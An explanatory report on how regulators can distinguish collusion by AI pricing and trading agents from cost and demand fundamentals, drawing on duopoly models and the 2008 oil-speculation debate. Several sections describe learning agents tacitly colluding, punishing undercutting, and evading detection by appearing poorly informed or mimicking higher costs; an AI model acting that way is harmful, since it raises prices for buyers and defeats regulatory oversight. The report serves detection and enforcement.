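# Telling collusion by AI trading agents apart from ordinary market fundamentals

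## Why prices alone cannot separate collusion from fundamentals

Algorithmic collusion occurs when software agents that set prices or place trades for rival firms keep profits above the competitive level by competing less aggressively with one another. Firms have used pricing software for decades in air travel, hotels and retail (UK Competition and Markets Authority, *AI and collusion*, 2026). Many newer agents use reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, record the resulting profit, and learn to favour the more profitable ones. Such agents have also reached financial markets, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that runs on reinforcement learning (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025).

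When AI trading agents earn unusually high profits, they may be colluding. But a change in costs or demand, or a common reaction to the same news, can produce the same prices and quantities. Economists call this an identification problem. Because different causes produce the same data, collecting more of the same data does not help a regulator tell them apart. The problem is older than AI trading agents. It complicated the debate over whether speculators drove up the oil price between 2003 and 2008, which *The Role of Speculation in Oil Markets* surveys, and a market with only two sellers is enough to demonstrate it.

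### Fundamentals, collusion, manipulation, speculation

The fundamentals of a price are the real factors that determine it: supply, demand, costs, inventories, and whatever people know or expect about these. Expectations count because a refiner who hears that a pipeline will close next month will pay more for oil today. Fundamentals can also make rivals change their prices together. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which know that demand is higher on weekdays and can all charge more on a Tuesday without colluding.

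In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices or profits above the non-collusive level through repeated behaviour, without an agreement or communication. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that economists call this "collusion" only because the outcome may resemble a cartel's. In a 1993 judgment that Hartline and colleagues quote, the US Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

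Economists disagree about what counts as collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) require evidence that rivals reward restraint and punish undercutting, because a high price alone may just mean that they failed to find a more profitable one. Dou and colleagues use the term more broadly, including for profits that arise because trading agents have wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades. Much of the dispute over learning algorithms comes from this difference.

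Manipulation is trading meant to profit by moving a price away from what supply and demand would produce. The *Futures Glossary* of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes it as any planned practice that "causes or maintains an artificial price", and describes an artificial price as one that a manipulation has affected. These descriptions are circular, so identifying manipulation requires estimating what the price would have been under supply and demand alone. A single trader can manipulate a price by "banging the close", which means buying or selling heavily in the closing period of a futures contract to shift the settlement price and profit from a larger position in options or swaps that pay out according to that price.

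Speculation has at least two meanings. In the CFTC's glossary, a speculator is a futures trader who does not hedge and aims to profit by anticipating price movements. *Quantifying the Role of Speculation in Oil Markets* (Kilian, 2018) defines a speculator in the physical market as anyone who buys crude oil for future use rather than current consumption. By that definition, a refiner that fills its tanks ahead of an expected shortage is speculating, and its purchases make today's price reflect expected scarcity, which is a fundamental.

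Each of these can occur without the others. Two petrol stations can collude to keep their prices up for years without making any speculative or deceptive trades. A trader can bang the close alone, and a refiner can keep its tanks full without colluding or distorting anything. Higher costs can also raise prices when there is no misconduct.

### One price, two explanations

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and buyers' demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity supplied. Each unit costs 10 to make. Each seller chooses how much to supply, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase the total. Economists call this Cournot competition.

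The non-collusive benchmark is the one-period Nash equilibrium, in which each seller maximizes its own profit given the other's current supply. If the sellers supply q₁ and q₂, the first earns (90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, which is largest at q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. Both sellers satisfy this condition when each supplies 30. The price is then 40, and each earns 900.

The joint-profit benchmark is the outcome a single firm, or a perfect cartel, would choose. Joint profit is (90 − Q) × Q, which is highest at an output of 45 units. The price is then 55, and each seller earns 1,012.5.

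An investigator who observes a price of 55 and sales of 45 could be looking at a cartel with a unit cost of 10, or at two sellers who compete as hard as before but have a unit cost of 32.5.

| | Unit cost | Price | Total quantity | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 10 | 40 | 60 | 900 |
| Cartel | 10 | 55 | 45 | 1,012.5 |
| No collusion, higher cost | 32.5 | 55 | 45 | 506.25 |

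The last column would settle the matter, but nobody can work out profit without knowing cost.

Watching for longer may not help either. Suppose demand grows to P = 130 − Q. The cartel raises its price to 70, while competing sellers with a constant cost of 32.5 per unit would charge only 65. An investigator could use that gap to tell them apart if unit costs were known to be constant, but they may rise with output. Suppose instead that each competing seller's cost of making one more unit is 10 plus the number of units it already makes. These sellers would charge 55 under the old demand and 70 under the new, just as the cartel does, and their price would keep matching the cartel's however far demand shifted up or down.

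Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, described the same problem for a monopoly and a perfectly competitive industry. Unless we know marginal costs, there is "no observable distinction" between them. Bresnahan's solution requires an event that changes the slope of demand as well as its height, and not every market has one.

*Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2024) describes sellers' behaviour by a conduct parameter θ, which runs from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for joint-profit maximisation. In the two-seller market, a price of 55 and a quantity of 45 imply a marginal cost of 55 − 45θ. The same price and quantity therefore fit a cartel (θ = 1) with a cost of 10, two non-colluding sellers (θ = ½) with a cost of 32.5, and perfect competition (θ = 0) with a cost of 55. Conduct and cost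 are "non-identified" when two different pairs of them yield the same price and quantity whatever happens to the outside factors that shift demand and cost. Matsumura and Otani observe that researchers can rarely identify conduct without detailed cost data or special knowledge of the industry, so they often just assume a model of competition.

Sellers whose true cost is 10 can behave as though it were 32.5 and still pass the test that Hartline and colleagues propose for pricing algorithms, because the regulator cannot observe their true cost. The researchers openly accept this gap in enforcement.

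Oil economists have run into the same problem with prices and inventories. *Oil Price Volatility and the Role of Speculation*, an International Monetary Fund paper, shows that the two move in the same direction whether the cause is revised expectations about fundamentals or mispricing in oil derivatives. These causes can therefore be impossible to tell apart in a standard statistical model of the oil market.

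In securities trading, collusion need not mean a high price. Dou and colleagues model a few informed traders, who each receive a private signal about an asset's value, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to that value. In the non-collusive benchmark, each informed trader maximises its own current profit and ignores the harm to the others. A cartel of the same traders would place smaller orders on the same information, because large orders push the price toward the asset's true value and reduce the remaining profit. An investigator would see a price that responds weakly to news, which poor information could also produce.

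### The profit gain

Where researchers do know the costs, as they do in a simulation, they can place an outcome between the two benchmarks. Calvano and colleagues use a measure they call the profit gain:

Δ = (observed profit − non-collusive profit) / (cartel profit − non-collusive profit)

Δ is 0 at the non-collusive outcome and 1 under a perfect cartel. If each of the two sellers earns 990, then Δ = 90/112.5 = 0.8, so their profits have risen four-fifths of the way to the perfect-cartel level. Those profits are 10% above the non-collusive level, because even a perfect cartel would add only 12.5% to profit in this market.

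A large Δ can thus reflect only a small difference in profit, which small errors about fundamentals can outweigh. If demand were P = 104.4 − Q instead of P = 100 − Q, the two sellers would earn 990 each without colluding. A regulator who had only the profit figures and underestimated the demand curve's intercept by about 4% would mistake ordinary competition for collusion with a Δ of 0.8.

Some studies report the distance in prices instead, which gives a different percentage. Profits of 990 correspond to a price of about 48.3, which is only 55% of the way from 40 to 55. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a simulated market with a non-collusive price of 1.47, a monopoly price of 1.93 and a realised price of 1.65. The realised price is 38% of the way from the non-collusive price to the monopoly price, but only about 12% above the non-collusive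 price.

A positive Δ also doesn't always indicate collusion. The agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiments pick from 15 prices, and the exact non-collusive price may not be among them. If they settle on the nearest price above it, Δ is about 0.12.

### Why sellers hold to a cartel

Each seller in a cartel has an incentive to cheat. If one keeps to its 22.5 units, the other earns the most by supplying 33.75. The price then drops to 43.75, and the cheater earns about 1,139 while the other seller earns about 759. If the two competed only once, both would expect this and the cartel would fail.

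They meet again, though, and that changes the sum. Suppose each seller returns to the non-collusive quantity for good as soon as anyone cheats. Cheating then brings in about 127 extra today and costs 112.5 in every later period, because the cheat earns 900 where it would have earned 1,012.5. Write δ for the value today of one unit of next period's profit. Sellers hold to the cartel if

1,012.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,139 + 900 × δ/(1 − δ),

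which works out to a δ of about 0.53 or more.

Ivaldi and colleagues give two conditions for a punishment to work. It must cost the cheat enough, and the others must find it in their interest to carry it out after the cheating. A return to 900 a period easily meets the second condition, since each seller is then already doing the best it can against the other. They also show why collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers. In their base case, where sellers of an identical product compete on price, two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 and three need 0.67, because with three, each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and more customers to steal.

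Milder restraint is easier to sustain. If each of the two sellers supplies 26 units, the price is 48, each earns 988, and a δ of 0.29 is enough to deter cheating. Sellers far too impatient to sustain the full cartel can therefore still reach a profit gain of 0.78.

Traders in a securities market usually cannot see one another's orders, so they must infer cheating from the price. In a price-trigger strategy, each trades cautiously until the price strays too far, then competes hard for a while as punishment. Dou and colleagues find that this strategy cannot work when noise trading is heavy, because traders can infer too little from the price about what the others did.

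The two explanations of the price of 55, high costs and collusion, differ in whether sellers would punish each other. If one seller floods the market for a single period, its rival has a reason to start a price war afterwards only if the two have a collusive arrangement to defend. But where sellers can see each other's moves, no seller in a working cartel has a reason to cheat, so years of trading records may contain no punishment.

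### Where a regulator can look

A regulator can draw on four kinds of evidence: price levels, reactions to a deviation, the algorithm itself, and changes when firms adopt or withdraw algorithms.

Price levels are the easiest evidence to collect and, without cost data, the weakest. The CMA uses machine learning and other tools to screen markets for algorithmic collusion, but it treats the results as one part of a wider body of evidence and not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis.

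An investigator can study how agents react by making one undercut the others for a single period and watching whether they punish it. The view that pricing algorithms collude depends heavily on this forced-deviation test. The test is simple to run in a simulation, but in a live market someone has to make the cut and bear its cost.

Examining the algorithm can mean reading its code, running it on invented inputs, or auditing the data it records while in use. Hartline and colleagues favour the audit. They argue that reading a deep neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and that invented inputs can miss the conditions in which collusion appears.

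Researchers can compare prices before and after firms adopt pricing algorithms. In the German petrol market, Assad and colleagues found that prices rose substantially once both stations in a local duopoly had switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Harrington (2024) proposes a related test for when several firms get their software from the same outside developer. If the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt it, the average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters. If each firm decided independently, the average should not depend on that number.

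## The view that traders' money drove the oil price

By the summer of 2008, oil cost nearly four times its average price in 2000, according to *The Financialization of Commodity Markets*, a review of the dispute by Cheng and Xiong (2013). The price peaked at $147 a barrel that July and collapsed by the end of the year. In the same period, pension funds, endowments and other financial investors put large sums into commodity futures, contracts to buy or sell a commodity on a later date at a price agreed now. Many people concluded that this money had pushed up the price of oil.

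On this view, investors could drive the oil price without conspiring. Its best-known advocate, the hedge fund manager Michael Masters, told the US Senate that the investors were individually "not acting with malicious intent". They all followed a similar buying rule, and Masters attributed the harm to their combined buying.

### Masters's argument

*Testimony of Michael W. Masters* (2008) attributes the rise in commodity prices to new demand from index investors, who track a commodity index by holding a fixed basket of futures. Prices had doubled or tripled in five years, yet supply looked ample and there were no queues at petrol stations, so Masters concluded that demand must have grown. The money in index strategies grew from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, and the 25 commodities in the indices rose in price by an average of 183% over five years.

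Masters gave several reasons why this money would move prices more than an ordinary speculator's. A pension fund that decides to put 2% of its assets into commodities buys that amount of contracts whatever the price. When its contracts near expiry, it "rolls" them, selling them and buying later ones, so it stays in the market as a buyer. The markets were also small. In 2004 all the outstanding futures in the 25 commodities were worth about $180 billion, and index investors added $25 billion that year. Rising prices then attracted more investors, which increased demand further.

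The last step in the argument links futures prices to the spot price, the price for immediate delivery. Sellers of physical oil often quote their price as the futures price minus a fixed amount, so Masters argued that a rise in futures prices reaches consumers at once.

Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. The $260 billion is a market value, so it includes the rise in prices that it is supposed to explain. Masters estimates that new money since the start of 2004 came to $167 billion, about two-thirds of the increase in market value. Masters also told senators that index investors' demand for petroleum had grown by 848 million barrels in five years, almost as much as the 920 million barrels by which China's had grown. But the Chinese figure is an increase in *annual* consumption. On the yearly figures in the testimony, China used about 2.9 billion barrels more over those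 five years than it would have used at its 2002 rate, while the index investors used no oil. A Bank of Canada article, *The Role of Financial Speculation in Driving the Price of Crude Oil*, warns against a similar comparison between a stock of contracts and a flow of oil.

Hamilton and Wu (2015), in *Effects of Index-Fund Investing on Commodity Futures Prices*, divide Masters's claim into two links. The first is that buying raises the futures price, and the second is that a higher futures price is enough to raise the spot price. The second link is harder to defend than the convention of quoting spot prices off futures prices suggests. People use less oil when it costs more, so if traders' buying had raised the spot price, unused barrels should have piled up in storage. Critics of the view point out that inventories did not jump.

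Cheng and Xiong suggest how investors' money could have raised the oil price without creating a surplus. A manufacturer who sees oil futures rise cannot tell whether investors' money or a strong world economy is behind it. If manufacturers assume the economy is strong, they buy more oil, and no surplus appears. This might explain why oil rose by more than 40% in the first half of 2008, when the United States was already in recession and China's growth was slowing. The European Central Bank raised interest rates that July, partly because commodity prices had risen so much. Cheng and Xiong present this explanation only as a possibility, and acknowledge that few studies have tested it.

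### How a Granger test works

Most researchers tested the first link, using records of traders' positions. A trader with a long position has agreed to buy and gains if the price rises, while one with a short position has agreed to sell and gains if it falls. The usual method is the Granger test, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It works as follows with daily data and a one-day lag.

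1. Forecast today's price change from yesterday's price change alone: Δpₜ = a + bΔpₜ₋₁ + error.
2. Add yesterday's change in the net position (long minus short) of one group of traders: Δpₜ = a + bΔpₜ₋₁ + cΔNₜ₋₁ + error.
3. Compare the errors. If positions had no predictive value, the second forecast would still fit slightly better by luck. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the observed one arising that way. When it is below 0.05, researchers usually conclude that positions "Granger-cause" prices.
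4. Exchange the two variables, to see whether past price changes help to predict positions.

In 2023 Storm and Breman revived the speculation view, attributing 24% to 48% of the rise in US oil prices between October 2020 and June 2022 to excessive speculation. Part of their evidence is that futures prices Granger-cause spot prices, which means only that futures prices help to predict spot prices. The same pattern would appear if news simply reached the futures market first. Similarly, a hedge fund that correctly foresees a pipeline closure will buy before the price rises, so its positions will predict the price even if its purchases have no effect on it.

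### The daily position records

In June 2008 the CFTC set up a task force with staff from other federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Treasury. For its *Interim Report on Crude Oil* (2008), the Interagency Task Force on Commodity Markets ran Granger tests on 1,378 daily observations from January 2003 to June 2008. It used confidential CFTC records of the positions of large traders, sorted into groups. The p-values for some of the groups were:

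| Group | Positions predict prices | Prices predict positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | 0.585 | 0.003 |
| Swap dealers | 0.832 | 0.114 |
| Oil producers | 0.449 | 0.032 |
| Manufacturers, mainly refiners | 0.191 | 0.048 |
| Floor brokers and traders | 0.494 | 0.741 |

Swap dealers matter most for Masters's argument because most index money reached the futures market through them. They are mostly banks that sell investors a return linked to a commodity index and then buy futures to cover themselves. No group's positions, including those of swap dealers, helped to predict prices. Hedge funds tended to respond to a price rise by selling, which is the opposite of what happens in a bubble. The Task Force got similar results for the steepest part of the boom, from January 2006, and over intervals of two to five days.

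Buyuksahin and Harris (2011), in *Do Speculators Drive Crude Oil Futures Prices?*, reached the same conclusion with daily CFTC data for 2000–2008. They found little evidence that speculators' positions led prices. Prices tended to lead positions instead. According to Hamilton and Wu's summary of the study, the exception was floor brokers and dealers, whose positions helped to predict the price one day ahead. The two investigations overlap, because Buyuksahin and Harris also co-wrote the CFTC paper that the Task Force used for much of its description of the futures market.

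The Task Force's second objection to Masters was that swap dealers were net short on average in the first five months of 2008, so they stood to gain if oil fell. In later testimony to the U.S. Senate, Masters estimated that index investors had bought about 187 million barrels of US crude futures in almost exactly those months. Both can be true, because the dealers had other clients who were betting on or insuring against a fall, and the two sets of bets cancelled out on the dealers' books. The Task Force inferred that these clients had largely offset any upward pressure from index investors, but the dealers' net short position doesn't show this. Every long position in a futures market has a short position against it, and Masters claimed that the price had to rise to persuade somebody to take the short side. That claim applies equally whether the seller was on the exchange or was another client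 of the same bank.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, was unconvinced by the report. AgWeb quotes him as saying there had to be some impact from nearly $250 billion that had not been in the markets a few years earlier. He did not estimate how large the impact was.

### What the tests could miss

The test uses daily data and compares one day's purchases with the next day's price change. If a fund buys 1,000 contracts at ten in the morning and the price jumps within five minutes, the test misses the effect, even if the price never comes back down. The Task Force listed this among the limitations of its analysis, and the concern is realistic. Hamilton and Wu cite work by Bessembinder and colleagues, which found that price effects on the days when index funds roll their contracts usually disappeared within 15 minutes.

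The price can even move before the purchase that causes it. Index funds roll their futures contracts on a schedule known in advance, and Cheng and Xiong describe research by Mou showing that hedge funds profited from this at the index investors' expense. If hedge funds buy first, the price rises before the index fund's position does. In a Granger test, the index fund would then appear to be reacting to the price.

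Investors' money can raise the price and leave c negative, positive or zero, so it is not clear which sign to look for. Suppose everyone expects oil to cost $100 next month and index investors bid the futures price up to $102. In Hamilton and Wu's model, the traders who sell to them want that $2 as payment for carrying risk, and the contract loses $2 on average as it approaches expiry, so index buying predicts a fall. If the money instead arrives in slow waves that push the price up over several months, index buying predicts a rise, and if the price adjusts fully on the first day, it doesn't predict later price changes.

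Another difficulty is that index investors' purchases can be uncorrelated with the price even when their demand moves it, because every buyer needs a seller. Suppose the market consists of index investors and hedgers, firms such as oil producers that use futures to protect themselves against price changes. Each group buys one fewer contract for every cent the price rises. One day the investors decide they want 10 more contracts. The price rises by 5 cents, so the investors buy only 5, and the hedgers sell them those 5. On another day the hedgers want 10 more. The price again rises by 5 cents, but now the hedgers buy 5 and the investors sell 5. If both kinds of day are equally common, the correlation between the investors' purchases and the price is zero.

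Cheng and Xiong think the main flaw in the literature is that researchers treated a change in one group's positions as that group's own decision, when half the time the group may have been accommodating somebody else's trades. The same problem affects evidence for the speculation view. *Speculation, Fundamentals, and Oil Prices*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes a strong correlation between weekly changes in money managers' positions and the oil price, but money managers could be moving the price or following it.

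The groups are crude. Cheng and Xiong report that hedgers' futures positions in wheat, corn, soybeans and cotton vary many times more than the harvests they are supposed to insure, and that price changes explain hedgers' short-term trading better than crop forecasts do. Many "hedgers" are evidently also trading for profit. The swap dealer category mixes dealers who serve index investors with dealers who serve airlines and oil companies. If one large fund moves the price while fifty others in its group do not, an average over the group may hide it. The Task Force tested only groups, although the CFTC's records came from individual large traders.

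### Oil positions estimated from wheat and cattle

*Investor Flows and the 2008 Boom/Bust in Oil Prices* (Singleton 2014) provided the most important evidence on Masters's side. Singleton argued that traders with imperfect information about supply, demand and inventories can make prices drift away from fundamentals, and looked for effects that take longer than a day or a week to appear. The main variable was the change in index investors' oil positions over the previous 13 weeks. Between September 2006 and January 2010, regressions that included it explained between 13% and 31% of the variation in the following week's return on oil futures. This is unusually high, since most researchers could predict almost nothing in this market.

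Nobody published weekly figures for index investors' oil positions. The CFTC published them for only 12 farm commodities, so Singleton estimated the oil positions with a method from the appendix to Masters's testimony. The method uses Kansas City wheat, which is in the Goldman Sachs index but not in its main rival. In January 2006 index investors held 21,366 contracts in this wheat, worth about $401 million. It made up 0.82% of the index, which implies that about $49 billion was tracking the whole index. US crude oil made up 31.3%, so the same investors should have held roughly $15 billion in oil. An error of $1 in the wheat figure therefore becomes an error of about $38 in the oil figure. Masters reduced this risk by averaging the wheat estimate with one from feeder cattle, and used soybean oil for the rival index.

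Sanders and Irwin (2014), in *Energy Futures Prices and Commodity Index Investment*, used better data, the actual daily positions of one large index fund from February 2007 to May 2012. When they repeated Singleton's regression with the number of oil contracts the fund held, the effect disappeared. When they added the fund's positions in the 12 farm commodities, the farm positions "predicted" oil returns but the oil positions did not. It makes little sense for purchases of corn and cattle to drive the price of oil when purchases of oil do not, and the relationship held only in 2007–2009.

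The fund held only 3% to 7.5% of all index investment, but Sanders and Irwin argue that it was representative because quarterly changes in the value of its holdings had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the industry. That correlation overstates how closely the fund matched the industry, since both values rise and fall with the same commodity prices.

Hamilton and Wu tried to improve the estimates by using all 12 farm commodities. The 13-week effect remained, so the choice of wheat and cattle had not created it. They then tested the effect on two years of data from after Singleton's sample ended. The regression's forecasts had a mean squared error of 24.01, worse than the 21.97 from predicting no change each week. They also found that the relationship had broken down twice within Singleton's own period, in September 2008 and January 2009. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the work,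 the estimated oil positions also appeared to track the S&P 500 share index from 2006 to 2009, but that correlation disappeared afterwards too. The most likely explanation is that investors' holdings, oil prices and share prices all fell and recovered together in the financial crisis.

### Trades with a known motive

Some researchers made more progress by finding a comparison group, or a reason for trading unrelated to the oil price. Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and Financialization of Commodities*, compared commodities in the two main indices with commodities outside them. From the early 2000s, the prices of different commodities in the United States increasingly moved together, and the change was much stronger for those in the indices. This did not happen in China, where one would also expect to see it if Chinese demand had been the cause.

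This is good evidence that index money changed how prices moved. It is much weaker evidence on whether oil was too expensive, because two prices can move together at any level. Hamilton and Wu also report the objection that emerging economies and the financial crisis had become more important to all commodities at once, although that does not explain why index membership should matter. The Task Force pointed out that the prices of coal, steel and onions also rose sharply, without established futures markets for investors to buy into.

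The cleanest evidence in Cheng and Xiong's review comes from Henderson, Pearson and Wang, who studied commodity-linked notes, bonds whose payout depends on a commodity's price. Futures prices rose in the two days around a new note's pricing date, and rose more for larger notes. Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong used a different outside cause, the stock market's expected volatility. When it jumped during the financial crisis, financial traders cut their positions in 12 farm commodities, prices fell, and hedgers took the other side of their trades.

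So investors' money can move futures prices, at least for a few days or when investors are under stress. None of these studies shows that this money produced anything close to the rise in oil prices between 2003 and 2008.

### Records for AI trading agents

A regulator investigating AI agents will repeat these failures if it collects only daily positions by type of trader. It needs a record of every order, amendment, cancellation and trade, timed by clocks that differ by less than the agents' reaction times. If agents respond within a millisecond, records accurate to the second cannot show which moved first.

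An investigator could not identify collusion from orders alone, because colluding traders who limit their trading, as in Dou and colleagues' model, can look merely badly informed. The investigator would also need a log showing, for each order, the prices the agent had seen and its forecast of the asset's value. The log would also help to separate agents that start a price movement from agents that respond to one.

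Many learning agents try some actions at random in order to learn, which can give investigators evidence that oil economists lacked. If the log marks those actions, an investigator can pick out orders that no news or price movement caused. These orders could serve the same purpose as the commodity-linked notes. This would not work for agents whose owners switch off random exploration before live trading, and the random orders may be too small to move a busy market.

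For each trade, the regulator should know both parties and whose incoming order completed it. This is much better than a net total, though it does not fully show who wanted the trade, since a patient buyer can wait for sellers to come. The same records should include privately negotiated swaps, because so much was hidden in the swap dealers' books in 2008.

A permanent identifier for each agent should replace labels such as "hedge fund". It should be linked to the agent's owner, its developer and the version of the model in use, since an agent retrained overnight may trade differently the next day. Sanders and Irwin's study shows why individual records matter. The positions of the fund they studied seemed to predict heating oil prices, but the effect vanished when they excluded two days in January 2008, on either side of a public holiday, when the fund had sold 801 contracts each day in what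 was probably thin trading. They could not have traced the effect to those two days with only group totals.

Each agent should keep the same identifier in every market where it trades, so that analysts don't have to infer its oil position from its wheat position. The records should also cover both calm and turbulent periods, and analysts should set some of them aside until they have chosen a test. Singleton's result looked strong until Hamilton and Wu tested it on two years of data that Singleton had not used.

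## The view that supply and demand explain the oil price

Economists who reject Masters's account mostly study the physical oil market instead of traders' positions. James Hamilton, Lutz Kilian and others argue that the price rose between 2003 and 2008 because demand from a growing world economy, above all in emerging Asia, rose faster than producers could increase supply. Their main evidence against speculation is that oil inventories did not grow.

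### Where the unsold oil should have gone

If speculators had pushed the spot price above the level at which production matches consumption, the unused barrels would have gone into storage, and stocks would have kept growing for as long as the price stayed above that level.

Speculators who only buy futures should have the same effect. If they push the futures price far enough above the spot price, a trader can buy oil today, store it, sell a futures contract and lock in a profit. These purchases raise both the spot price and the amount of oil in storage.

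Knittel and Pindyck (2013), in *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation*, calculated how much oil would have gone into storage if speculation alone had raised the price. They started from US consumption of 540 million barrels a month at a price of $60, roughly the situation in 2007. They assumed that a 1% rise in price cuts demand by 0.2% and raises supply, including imports, by 0.2% (price elasticities of −0.2 and 0.2). If speculation had raised the price to $130, suppliers would have offered 630 million barrels a month and users would have wanted about 463 million. The difference, about 168 million barrels, would have gone into storage every month, doubling US commercial stocks in less than two months. Instead, those stocks fell by 28 million barrels over 2007.

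Halving both elasticities still leaves 84 million barrels a month to store. Each elasticity would have to be about 0.006 for the price to stay at $130 with only 5 million barrels a month going into storage.

Hamilton pointed out that speculation could still raise the oil price in one case, where drivers buy the same amount of petrol whatever it costs. Refiners could then pass on any increase in the price of crude, and no oil would go unsold. Hamilton's review of earlier studies put the short-run elasticity of oil demand at −0.06, which is low enough to take this possibility seriously.

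### Kilian and Murphy's model

Total stocks can mislead, because several things affect them at once. A war can cut production and drain the tanks while fear of further losses leads refiners to fill them. Kilian and Murphy (2011), in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market*, built a statistical model to separate these effects. It uses four monthly series from February 1973 to August 2009:

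- the percentage change in world crude oil production
- an index of world economic activity that Kilian built from shipping rates for dry cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain
- the inflation-adjusted price that US refiners pay for imported crude
- the change in stocks of crude oil above ground.

The method works as follows.

1. Forecast each series from the previous 24 months of all four. The forecast errors are that month's surprises.
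2. Treat the surprises, e, as a mixture of four unobserved shocks, ε, so that e = Bε. Each column of the matrix B holds the immediate effects of one shock on the four series.
3. Estimate how the surprises vary together. This reveals only the product BB′. If D is any rotation matrix, then BD gives the same product and fits the data just as well, so the data alone cannot determine the shocks.
4. Draw D at random many times, and discard every version whose effects contradict a list of economic restrictions.

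Three of the shocks have an economic meaning. A flow supply shock is an unexpected change in production. A flow demand shock is a change in how much oil people want for current use, mostly because of the business cycle. A speculative demand shock is a change in how much oil people want to store because they expect future scarcity. The fourth shock covers everything else, such as weather and changes in storage technology.

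Kilian and Murphy required each shock to have these immediate effects, taking the case where it raises the price:

| | Loss of supply | More demand for current use | More speculative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil production | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Economic activity | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Real oil price | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Stocks | No restriction | No restriction | Rise |

The last column follows from the storage argument. Extra barrels in storage have to come from higher production or lower consumption.

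These signs still allow many implausible versions of the model, so Kilian and Murphy added limits on the elasticities. A 1% price rise caused by demand could raise production by at most 0.025% within a month. The elasticity of demand had to lie between −0.8 and 0. They also required that after a loss of supply, the price stay up for a year while production and economic activity stay down.

Of 5 million random draws, 14 satisfied every restriction. Kilian and Murphy reported the one whose demand elasticity was closest to their median estimate. The other 13 gave the same main results, so the choice among the 14 mattered little for those results. This agreement does not test the restrictions themselves, because all 14 draws satisfy them.

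In the long run, flow demand accounted for 87% of the variation in the real oil price, speculative demand for 9% and supply for 3%. Flow demand also explained nearly all of the rise from 2003 to mid-2008. Speculative demand did not contribute noticeably, even in 2007–2008. Kilian and Murphy (2014) kept this conclusion in the published version.

This view is right only if demand repeatedly came as a surprise over five years. Kilian and Murphy cite work by Kilian and Hicks showing that professional forecasters persistently underestimated world growth in that period, which makes the repeated surprises more plausible than they first seem.

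The same model detects speculation in other episodes, so its failure to find any in 2003–2008 is stronger evidence against speculation in that period. In 1979, after the Iranian Revolution, speculative demand rose sharply from May onwards, although world oil production increased that year. In 1986, after Saudi Arabia stopped cutting its output to support the price, a drop in speculative demand made the price fall further.

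When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the oil price jumped but stocks fell only slightly. Neither a loss of supply nor a rush to store oil explains this on its own. Kilian and Murphy argue that both happened, and that lost production drained stocks while buyers who feared for Saudi Arabia's oil added to them. Both raised the price, and Kilian and Murphy attribute about a third of that month's increase to speculative demand and two-thirds to supply.

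Kilian and Murphy also used the model to estimate how strongly buyers respond to price. Earlier researchers had often compared prices and quantities directly, which understates the response because growing demand raises both. Kilian and Murphy used only price changes caused by supply shocks. Their median estimate of the price elasticity of demand was −0.44 when they measured quantity by production, and −0.26 once they allowed for oil that refiners took out of storage. The 68% range for the second figure is −0.54 to −0.09, so Hamilton's zero-response case looks unlikely.

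A larger elasticity strengthens the inventory test but makes the price rise harder to explain by demand. The average monthly price rose from $54.51 in January 2007 to $133.37 in July 2008. If supply was fixed, demand at an unchanged price had to grow by 5.5% to cause this rise with an elasticity of −0.06, and by 26% with an elasticity of −0.26. Defenders of the fundamentals view therefore need to use the same elasticity in both arguments.

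### A simpler calculation

In the published version of their paper, Knittel and Pindyck (2016) estimated the effect of speculation without a large statistical model. They assumed that fundamentals shift the supply and demand curves but leave the elasticities unchanged. The part of a price change due to speculation is then

Δ ln P = Δ ln(X/Q) / (η_S − η_D),

where X is the amount supplied, Q is the amount consumed, and η_S and η_D are the elasticities of supply and demand. When X exceeds Q, stocks are growing.

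US supply fell from 582.9 million barrels in January 2007 to 566.5 million in July 2008, while consumption fell from 577.5 million to 562.0 million. The ratio of supply to consumption fell slightly, from 1.0093 to 1.0080, and seasonally adjusted stocks fell by 37.75 million barrels. With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of −0.2, speculation lowered the price by an estimated 0.31% over a period in which the price more than doubled. Smaller elasticities would make the estimated effect larger but still negative.

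The small number is less precise than it looks, because adding up the monthly changes cancels out everything between the first month and the last. The result therefore depends on how fast stocks were growing in those two months. For September 2010 to April 2011, Knittel and Pindyck's formula gives −10.43%, mainly because stocks grew by 11 million barrels in the first month. They conclude that speculation cannot explain the sharp price changes, but accept that it may have had some effect.

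A harder problem is that strong demand could have been draining stocks while speculators were adding to them. The formula uses only the net change, so it can't separate the two effects. Kilian and Murphy's model can in principle, which is the main reason to use the more complicated method.

### Oil left in the ground

Speculators can also raise the price without adding much oil to storage if producers keep their oil underground. Hamilton described how investors might push up the futures price by buying futures. Producers would take the higher price as a sign that oil will soon be worth more, and pump less today.

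Juvenal and Petrella (2014), in *Speculation in the Oil Market*, tried to measure this effect. They defined a speculative shock as one that lowers production while raising both the price and above-ground stocks. They distinguished it from an "inventory demand" shock, in which people store oil because they fear a shortage and production rises to meet the extra demand. The inventory demand shock is close to what Kilian and Murphy call speculative.

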